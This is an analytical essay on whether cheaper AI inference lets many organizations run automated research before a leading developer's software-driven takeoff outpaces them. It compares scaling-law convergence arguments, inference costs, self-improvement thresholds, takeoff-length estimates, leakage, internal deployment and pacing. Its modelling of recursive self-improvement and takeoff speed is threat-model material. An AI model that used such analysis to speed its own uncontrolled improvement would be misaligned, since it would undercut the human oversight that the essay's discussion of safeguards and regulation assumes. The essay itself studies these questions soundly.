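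Leaders' budgets may not keep growing. Epoch AI compares AI with earlier computing, whose share of the American economy grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 and then shrank. People who already have a good phone gain little from a second one. If demand for AI levelled off in the same way, better efficiency would mostly reduce spending, and followers would catch up. Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising, because AI that can replace workers has a much larger market than phones.

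### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will get close to large ones. They work at MIT FutureTech, a research group that also produced the price study. Their argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of human text. They take an established scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

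C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.7 is the loss that remains however large C gets. Ten times as much computation removes only 30% of the rest. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training a model each year. A leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year from better chips, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years is

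gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where 0.85 is the removable loss of a $1,000 model at the start. The gap is widest at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

and then shrinks. The same equations also show how long the meek developer would need to match the leader's model from a given year:

| Years since start | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss | Meek developer's wait to match that model |
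|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 14.0 years |

The meek developer's loss converges on the leader's, but its lag in time grows by about 11 months a year. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that diminishing returns could act like a ceiling, so the two papers disagree less about the mechanism than about what to measure. The meek developer catches up if a small difference in loss means a small difference in what models can do, but the lag matters more if each further reduction in loss makes something valuable possible.

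The size and date of the peak depend on the assumptions. With an older scaling law whose exponent is 0.057, the gap keeps widening for nine or ten years. Gundlach and colleagues found that it makes little difference if the leader's spending stops growing after five years, because by then the leader gets so little from extra computation.

They translated loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found the same rise and fall in the leader's advantage. For tasks that require several correct answers in a row, they raised the score to the power of the number of answers. The more answers a task required, the longer the leader's advantage lasted. Suppose the leader gets 95% of steps right and the follower 90%. The leader then succeeds on 60% of ten-step jobs and the follower on 35%. If they improve to 99.5% and 99%, the gap on ten-step jobs shrinks to about 5 points, but on 100-step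 jobs the leader succeeds 61% of the time and the follower 37%. The large gap has moved to longer jobs, the kind research agents do.

Another of their tests measures how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human text better. With a 5% chance of error, the number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 79 after fifteen. The models do become harder to tell apart, as Gundlach and colleagues say, and a human reader would need many more tokens than an ideal observer. But 79 tokens is one short paragraph, and the record of a single agent's job can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

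### How the prediction compares with the data

Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. On the exam MMLU-Pro, their scores had become remarkably close by May 2025. When the researchers grouped models by number of parameters instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They predicted from their equations that the gap for 7-billion-parameter models would be widest around 2027, but in the data it was widest in 2023 and 2024.

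Prices may also have converged because followers were catching up with a leader whose models had mostly stopped becoming more capable. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on its composite measure in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. In 2026, with the leaders advancing again, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

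Gundlach and colleagues make an even stronger prediction about running models. They assume that the size of model a fixed budget per token can run grows ninefold each year, a rate they take from Epoch AI's slowest estimate of falling prices. A model ten times as large corresponds to a hundred times as much training computation, so a user with a fixed budget can soon run the best model in existence. Their figures imply that the cost of running the newest model falls about fourfold a year, but their later price study found that it rose 3- to 18-fold. The assumption may be roughly right per token, but it leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

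Gundlach and colleagues also restrict the argument to models that learn from a fixed body of human text. Only a limited number of abilities help predict that text, and larger models learn increasingly rare ones. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach abilities that go beyond human text, and they are uncertain whether their result holds there. Automated research would probably depend heavily on those methods, so the case for convergence is weakest for the abilities that would matter most to a follower's fleet.

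### Paying at every use

Reasoning models raise a further problem for followers, because much of these models' ability comes from writing more before they answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. When o1 did 100 times as much reasoning per question, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much reinforcement learning in training, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already made the inexpensive increases in reinforcement learning, which left longer reasoning as the main way to turn more computation into better results.

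Longer reasoning adds a cost every time someone uses the model, whereas training is paid for once. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord concludes that this would make open-weight models somewhat less important. If good performance needs 100 times as much inference, anyone who downloads or steals the parameters still has to pay for that inference. Chips that could have run the 30,000 agents of the reference fleet would then run only 300. Users with more money would also get better results from the same model.

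Longer reasoning can help small actors that have only a few important tasks. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Someone who wants a few answers about biological weapons could afford that, though it would be far too expensive for a large service. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. Many followers could then afford an occasional breakthrough, but not routine ones. Ord notes that longer reasoning often stops improving performance at some point.

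Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is temporary. He agrees that longer reasoning often gives better returns than more reinforcement learning, and that new abilities can be expensive at first. But Ord looked at models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis doesn't measure how cheap the same ability becomes later. Denain estimates that this cost falls 5- to 10-fold each year. In his example, the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If the cost falls 10-fold each year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Anthropic also substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

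Denain also doubts the estimate of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes come from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of smaller models, scores on comparable benchmarks rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another.

Ord and Denain are mostly right about different things. Denain describes the access effect, in which a follower that needs 100 times as much inference has to wait 2 to 2.9 years for prices to fall enough to make up the difference. Ord describes the frontier, where each new level brings a new burden that only the leader can pay for immediately. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord says his doubts about inference scaling are about exploding costs, so a benchmark that ignores cost might keep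 showing steady progress.

Spending can rise without a model becoming less efficient, because larger tasks take more compute. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes comparing the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If a job costs the model 100 times as much but also takes a person 100 times as long, the model is no less economical. If newer models do longer tasks at the same low share of human cost, Ord's worry doesn't apply to that improvement. For a follower with a fixed budget, though, the larger job still costs 100 times as much.

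### Making up for a tenfold gap in computing power

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If both developers become five times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold, so an efficient method can close it only by helping the poorer developer much more than the richer one.

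A developer with less computing power might invent better methods than its rivals. It has a reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, while a leader has more to lose from a failed training run. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and most of AI developers' spending on computing power goes to experiments. OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of it, invented many of the most important methods, including reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks developers with more computing power are more likely to innovate faster.

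Followers can also try to catch up by copying leaders. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training computation. But a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would use those months to advance. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't remove their need for research. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

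Distillation probably helps followers most, since leaders have no better model to learn from, but the several-fold saving that Epoch AI tentatively estimates isn't enough to close a tenfold gap. The best counterexample is DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. But reasoning was a new method with unusually large gains, and followers can't count on another like it.

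Reaching a level that someone else has already reached may be much easier than all this suggests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing level fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier research had found about threefold. At the higher rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach a given level 7 to 10 months after the leader, compared with about 25 months at the threefold rate. One commenter on the paper's LessWrong version called this an overestimate for several reasons. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how fast followers reach old levels, not how fast the leader advances.

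Leaders have one more advantage, which grows as AI gets better at research. A developer with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many agents on its own research, or run better agents that it hasn't released. Epoch AI judged in April that this benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the gap in ability could widen even while the gap in computing power stays tenfold.

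### Fixed thresholds and relative position

Whether followers' lag matters depends on what people do with the models. Some dangers require only a fixed level of ability. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a better model elsewhere may offer little protection. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone designs a toxic agent with a somewhat weaker model, and even a very capable protein predictor may not make a cure easy to find. They advise governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour the attacker and to prepare ways of restricting them early.

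Whether a cyberattack succeeds depends on what both the attacker and the leader can do. An attacker with a year-old model can break into systems that nobody has repaired. A leader with a better model, or many more copies of the same one, could find the weaknesses first, but that protects people only if the owners of the systems install the repairs.

In direct competition, a small advantage can be decisive. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where slightly faster software can take most of the profit, and lawsuits, where only one side wins. Gundlach and colleagues make the same exception to their argument for convergence. In competitive games, small differences in strength can decide many matches, so a player whose computing power keeps growing may keep widening its lead until both players approach perfect play. The same presumably applies to military uses and to competition between AI developers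 to build the most capable system.

Most benefits of automated research depend on reaching a fixed level of capability. A hospital whose agents find a useful treatment benefits even if a richer company has better agents, although that company might patent the treatment first. Research on AI itself is different, because a follower running last year's agents will often rediscover what the leader already knows. The follower can still build useful products with the results, but it can't use them to compete for the lead.

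Thompson, in slides also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, says that if only large models had advanced abilities, a few companies or countries would dominate, and protecting models from theft would become crucial because running a stolen model costs much less than training one. If small models had these abilities too, poorer countries and cybercriminals would both get better tools.

The follower's lag is also the time available to prepare for a dangerous ability before it spreads. In the two-budget example, that time is 1.4 years, and it lengthens if the leader raises its spending faster than the follower. Gundlach and colleagues call such a period a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few developers while those developers learn to handle the ability safely. They suggest that a very large investment by a trustworthy organization could lengthen the window,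 but they warn that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power.

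## Whether the spread is faster than a takeoff

Hundreds of organizations could probably pay for the reference fleet one to four years after its cost falls to $1 billion a year. Whether that leaves many of them able to compete depends on how far the leading developer gets in the meantime. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every estimate of its length comes from a model or from someone's judgement.

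### A simulated takeoff on a fixed stock of chips

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) follows up Forethought's earlier report with simulations. They start when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The simulations hold the number of chips constant and model only improvements in software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. The result depends mainly on three quantities.

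One factor is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden put it between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They say the effective computing power behind leading models has recently grown about tenfold a year, with half of that growth (on a log scale) coming from software, so software efficiency doubles about every seven months. At eight times that pace, it would double every 27 days.

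Another is the return to research, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Because AI now supplies the research effort, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p reflects how much a larger research effort helps at any one time. Suppose p is 0.3. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last, and after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, a doubling takes half as long as at the start. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 5% longer, and after 20 of them a doubling takes nearly three times as long. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump.

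The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit, and they guess 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software approaches that limit, r falls towards zero.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing values for all three at random each time. The takeoff produced at least three years of ordinary AI progress within one year in about 60% of runs and within four months in about 40%. It produced ten years of progress within one year in about 20% of runs and within four months in about 10%.

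These odds depend heavily on the initial speed-up. If software improved at eight times its old pace for a year and never accelerated, the year would bring eight years of software progress. That equals four years of ordinary AI progress, since software supplies only half of it. The eightfold figure is an informed guess based on surveys of AI researchers, a list of things automated researchers could do, and a simple economic formula. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They assume a fixed stock of chips, which probably makes the simulated takeoff too slow, and no pauses for safety checks or legal review, which makes it too fast.

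### Whether chips would hold it back

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine that assumption. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

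Here K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human and automated. F combines them into effective research effort. The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, θ sets the overall pace, and γ sets how much chips matter relative to labour. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, because labour can largely replace chips if σ is above 1, while research needs both if it is below 1.

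Take a company that multiplies its research labour by 1,000 and keeps the same chips, with γ at one half:

| σ | Effective research effort, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

With σ at 0.5, no number of agents can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that runaway growth then requires φ above 1, which they find implausible, because human researchers alone would in that case have set off an explosion. With σ above 1, it requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, and earlier research suggests that this is possible. (At exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.)

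Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A strong shift towards computing power would mean the two are good substitutes, and the estimate of 2.58 implies that they are. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted K as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, since experiments grow as models do, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

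The data aren't enough to determine which is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that most of developers' spending on computing goes to experiments. It also forces the number of large experiments to be constant, which Whitfill and Wu concede could badly distort the second estimate.

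The value of σ matters to followers as much as to the leader. If it is well below 1, takeoff is slower, but cheap tokens are also worth less to an organization with few chips.

### The feedback so far

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they reduce the condition for it to a product of three terms:

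return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

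Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the middle term. As a check, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and reaching 15% would have taken a gain of about ninefold. They think even fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that AI isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

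But they also expect the figure to rise as models improve, and an average over 16 points hides the recent trend. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, notes that the gain reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in about seven months. It puts the index's current growth at 15 points a year, or about 9 points in seven months. A 3.2-fold rise over 9 points is about 14% per point, just short of the threshold. This calculation is generous, because the earlier survey covered heavy users of Claude's coding tool and both surveys measured coding, which is only part of research. The later model was also above trend, which would spread the gain over more points. Even so, the feedback may be closer to sustaining itself than the 9% average suggests.

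An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. If each part initially accounts for half the cost and AI speeds up only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, which is about seven months of software progress at the usual pace. They think such a spurt is most likely in work that a program can check quickly, such as making models cheaper to run, and that improvements to a model's basic design would lag. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists wrote that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

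Outsiders might not notice the start of a takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold using a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. A company can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number stays below 1. Followers and governments that wait for a visible acceleration could therefore lose some of their time to respond.

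### Other estimates of length

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researcher's taste, meaning the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. In the third, it improves itself without people. Coding matters less over time because the company runs short of chips for experiments, so further acceleration has to come mainly from better taste. With median settings and taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

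Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, got a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production. In August 2026 the group began simulating the leader's training runs explicitly, which made takeoff somewhat slower. His colleague Brendan Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks the model may have missed.

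METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one poorly known parameter can move the date of fully automated coding in this model from 2028 to 2049. The objection concerns when a takeoff would start more than how long it would last. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating that date, and all three gave similar results. But Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, said in 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

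Others measure a takeoff between different start and end points. A 2023 model that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published measures from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research.

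| Source | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated AI research | Three more years of ordinary progress | 60% within a year, 40% within four months |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | AI beyond top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under one year, 50% under four, 75% under ten |
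| Open Philanthropy | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | Median three years |
| Davidson and colleagues | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Explosive growth | Within six years |

Three months is near the fast end of these estimates. One year and five years are both well within the range. The estimates are not independent, because Tom Davidson worked on three of the five and the AI Futures Project's model belongs to the same tradition of growth models.

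### Three takeoffs against the delay

To compare takeoff with diffusion, start both clocks on the day the leader first runs the reference fleet on a model that can do research with little supervision. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that six years of ordinary progress separate AI that can automate AI research from a superintelligent researcher. Suppose that every takeoff covers that distance at a steady pace, and that the closest rival is seven months behind, which is about how far the AI Futures Project puts Chinese developers behind the best American models. If the rival goes through the same takeoff seven months later, then on the day the leader finishes:

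| Length of takeoff | Pace, compared with ordinary progress | Leader's advantage over the rival, in years of ordinary progress | Organizations running the reference fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 24 times | 6.3 | One, or a few if rivals are only weeks behind |
| One year | 6 times | 3.5 | A few, or dozens if someone sells a capable model |
| Five years | 1.2 times | 0.7 | Hundreds |

The last column assumes that prices fall at their usual rate, about 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. The fleet's price would fall from $1 billion a year to about $680 million after three months and about $220 million after one year. By the rough counts of research budgets given earlier, about 30 companies could pay the three-month price with 10% of their budgets, and about 100 could pay the one-year price. With only 1% of their budgets, about 2 and 9 companies could. Many of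 them would still lack chips or staff, and none could start until somebody sold or released a good enough model. After five years, the agents would cost very little, but chips for their experiments could still cost around $100 million a year.

A takeoff would probably accelerate, so the leader would make more of its progress near the end, and its advantage in a one-year takeoff would be larger than 3.5 years. The five-year row is barely a takeoff. If the leader made 15 years of progress in those five years, three times the usual pace, the rival would be 1.75 years behind and hundreds of organizations could still run the reference fleet.

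Newcomers would be running automated research at the level the leader had at the start. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to describe what six years of progress would do. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast. A newcomer with the reference fleet would have a thousandth as many agents, each much weaker.

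### Efficiency gains that leak

The table above gives followers the usual fall in prices, while the leader's software improves far faster than usual. If the leader's discoveries reach everyone, prices fall faster too. Chips don't improve any faster, so only the algorithmic part of the decline speeds up. With Gundlach and colleagues' factors for open-weight models, 3.2 a year from algorithms and 1.43 from hardware, the time until a $1 billion fleet costs $100 million is

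t = ln(10) / (s′ × ln 3.2 + ln 1.43)

s′ = 1 + (share that leaks) × (s − 1)

where s is how many times faster than usual the leader's software improves. When s is large and everything leaks, this comes close to dividing the delay by s. If chips stay fixed, software has to supply all six years of progress instead of half, so s is twice the pace in the earlier table:

| Length of takeoff | s | Wait if nothing leaks | If a quarter leaks | If everything leaks |
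|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 48 | 18 months | 1.8 months | 2 weeks |
| One year | 12 | 18 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Five years | 2.4 | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |

If a quarter of the extra gains leak, the price falls far enough before the takeoff ends in all three cases, but if nothing leaks, this happens only in the five-year case. The leader's secrecy therefore matters about as much as the length of the takeoff.

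The short waits are too optimistic because some delays don't shrink when software improves. An organization has to approve the money, sign contracts for chips, hire people and learn to direct the agents. If that takes six months, no newcomer can start automated research before a three-month takeoff ends, no matter what leaks. The formula also assumes that every software improvement lowers running cost, but some would only make training more efficient.

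A leader that finds a cheaper way to run its model can spread the gain without revealing its method. If it lowers its prices, every customer benefits on the same day. But those customers then depend on the leader, which can raise prices, limit use or, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, reduce the help it gives to people developing competing models.

Theft would spread more capability, because the thief gets the model itself. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have enough security to stop criminal groups and insiders, partly because neither is yet secure against current AI agents. It says the model parameters may be better protected than other secrets.

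Leakage may also be lower than in the past. Human researchers have spread ideas by changing employers and publishing papers, but automated researchers don't change employers, and a company in the middle of a takeoff would have good reason to publish less. Developers already disclose little. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend running AI for their own research.

### Models kept inside or released with restrictions

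The 18-month wait starts when followers can first buy or download a research-capable model, or when a second developer matches it. The leader can start its own takeoff earlier. For example, the AI Futures Project dates the start of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

Six weeks of the one-year takeoff would bring about as much progress as eight months at the ordinary rate. Six weeks of the three-month takeoff would bring nearly three years' worth, almost half of the takeoff's total progress. A developer that expected a takeoff might also wait much longer than six weeks, since each month of sole use would be worth more to it than the lost sales.

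Restrictions can continue after release. Reuters reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organizations and planned to reach ordinary paying users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, which is a sensible precaution against hacking. But a developer could use the same approach for research, and sell a model that answers most questions but declines to improve other AI systems. The published price would then be irrelevant to anyone who wanted to run the reference fleet.

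Open-weight developers can shorten this delay because they don't need the leader's permission. Their models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on sale, so they would be further behind a model that the leader kept to itself. An open-weight model could plausibly arrive about halfway through a one-year takeoff, but it would arrive after a three-month takeoff had ended.

### Bidding for chips

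The leader would also compete with followers for chips, and a takeoff would let it pay more for them. If its unreleased model did five times as much research per chip as the model everyone else used, it could pay up to five times the rent and still get at least as much research per dollar. If such bidding doubled the price of a fleet, followers would have to wait about five and a half months longer to afford one, at the usual rate of cost decline.

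Some of the shift towards internal use has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automated workforce of each leading American developer will reach tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By then the leader's fleet would be several times as large as the reference fleet.

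Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to make better models. The loop strengthens whichever company sells the best model. It also gives that company a reason to keep selling, because using all its chips for its own research would end the income that pays for them, unless investors covered the gap. Followers that have already rented chips on long-term contracts are protected at least until renewal. The leader's advantage in bidding for chips is therefore probably larger in a five-year takeoff, when contracts expire and new data centres open, than in a three-month one, when the supply of chips is almost fixed and mostly committed.

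### Plural in time, or too late

The LessWrong essay *Is the cat out of the bag?* argues that others would be catching up while any decisive advantage took effect, and the case has grown stronger since. It requires only a few rivals close behind, and a price that falls fast enough to bring in the rest before the leader is out of reach. Kokotajlo, whose group's *AI 2027* scenario describes a very fast takeoff, doesn't expect any real company to have as large a lead as the fictional one. Davidson and Houlden cite two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software acceleration would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. That gain is only about two years of software progress at the ordinary pace, so if they are right, the leader would not get far. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, though loose, puts the feedback below the threshold. And if a quarter of the leader's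 gains leak, prices fall fast enough to keep up even with a fast takeoff.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued the opposite. Whitfill and Wu quote him as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. On this view, a lead of a few months is harmless at the ordinary pace of progress but decisive once that pace rises sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in power. The leader chooses when to release its model, what the model will refuse to do and how many chips to buy. Followers pay less over time, but for a level of capability that no longer lets them compete.

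Both sides could be right, depending on how long takeoff lasts. If it takes several years, cheap inference probably keeps many organizations in contention, and hundreds could run the reference fleet well before the end. If it takes a year or less, the number of contenders depends mostly on whether a few other leading developers are within a few months of the first. Those companies have their own models and chips, so the price of tokens makes little difference to them. In that case, cheap inference would still spread useful research ability widely, but too late to affect who leads.

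### Pacing

All the estimates of takeoff length above assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The AI Futures Project now says explicitly that it forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. It recommends going slower, and in July 2026 its *AI 2040* set out a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

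Slowing the leader gives followers time to catch up. If the leader alone paused for seven months, a rival seven months behind would draw level, and a longer pause would put the rival ahead. A ten-year delay is longer than any of the waits calculated earlier for the reference fleet, including the nine years an organization with $10 million would need at Zhu's slow rate of 1.7 a year. People who fear a single dominant developer can count this in favour of pacing. Cunningham and colleagues give a separate reason for pacing, which is that a sudden jump in ability leaves less time to build safeguards, and laws and regulators may lag behind it.

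The same effect is an argument against pacing. By the end of a long pause, hundreds of organizations might be able to run automated research, some of them careless or hostile, and any of them could try to start its own takeoff. A limit on the largest developers also does not constrain a small laboratory that finds a much more efficient way to train models. *AI 2040* tries to address this by slowing progress in algorithms as well as the growth in computing power. If algorithms stopped improving and hardware kept getting cheaper by a factor of 1.43 a year, the price of the fleet would take about 6.4 years to fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and about 13 years to reach $10 million. Even under a strict pause, organizations that could spend $100 million would therefore be able to run automated research before 2040, but most of those that could spend only $10 million would not.

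Most proposals for regulating AI track chips, but Forethought points out that a takeoff driven by software could happen with no change in the number of chips. Under any agreement, regulators would also have to follow the research inside companies and test the strongest models in internal use. Pausing only the training of new models would still let developers run more agents on the models they already have.

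Slowdowns can also be unplanned. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of $85 billion worth over three years. Cancellations like these slow the leader, but they don't help followers the way a pause would, because they make chips scarcer for everyone, and the organizations with the smallest budgets lose out first.
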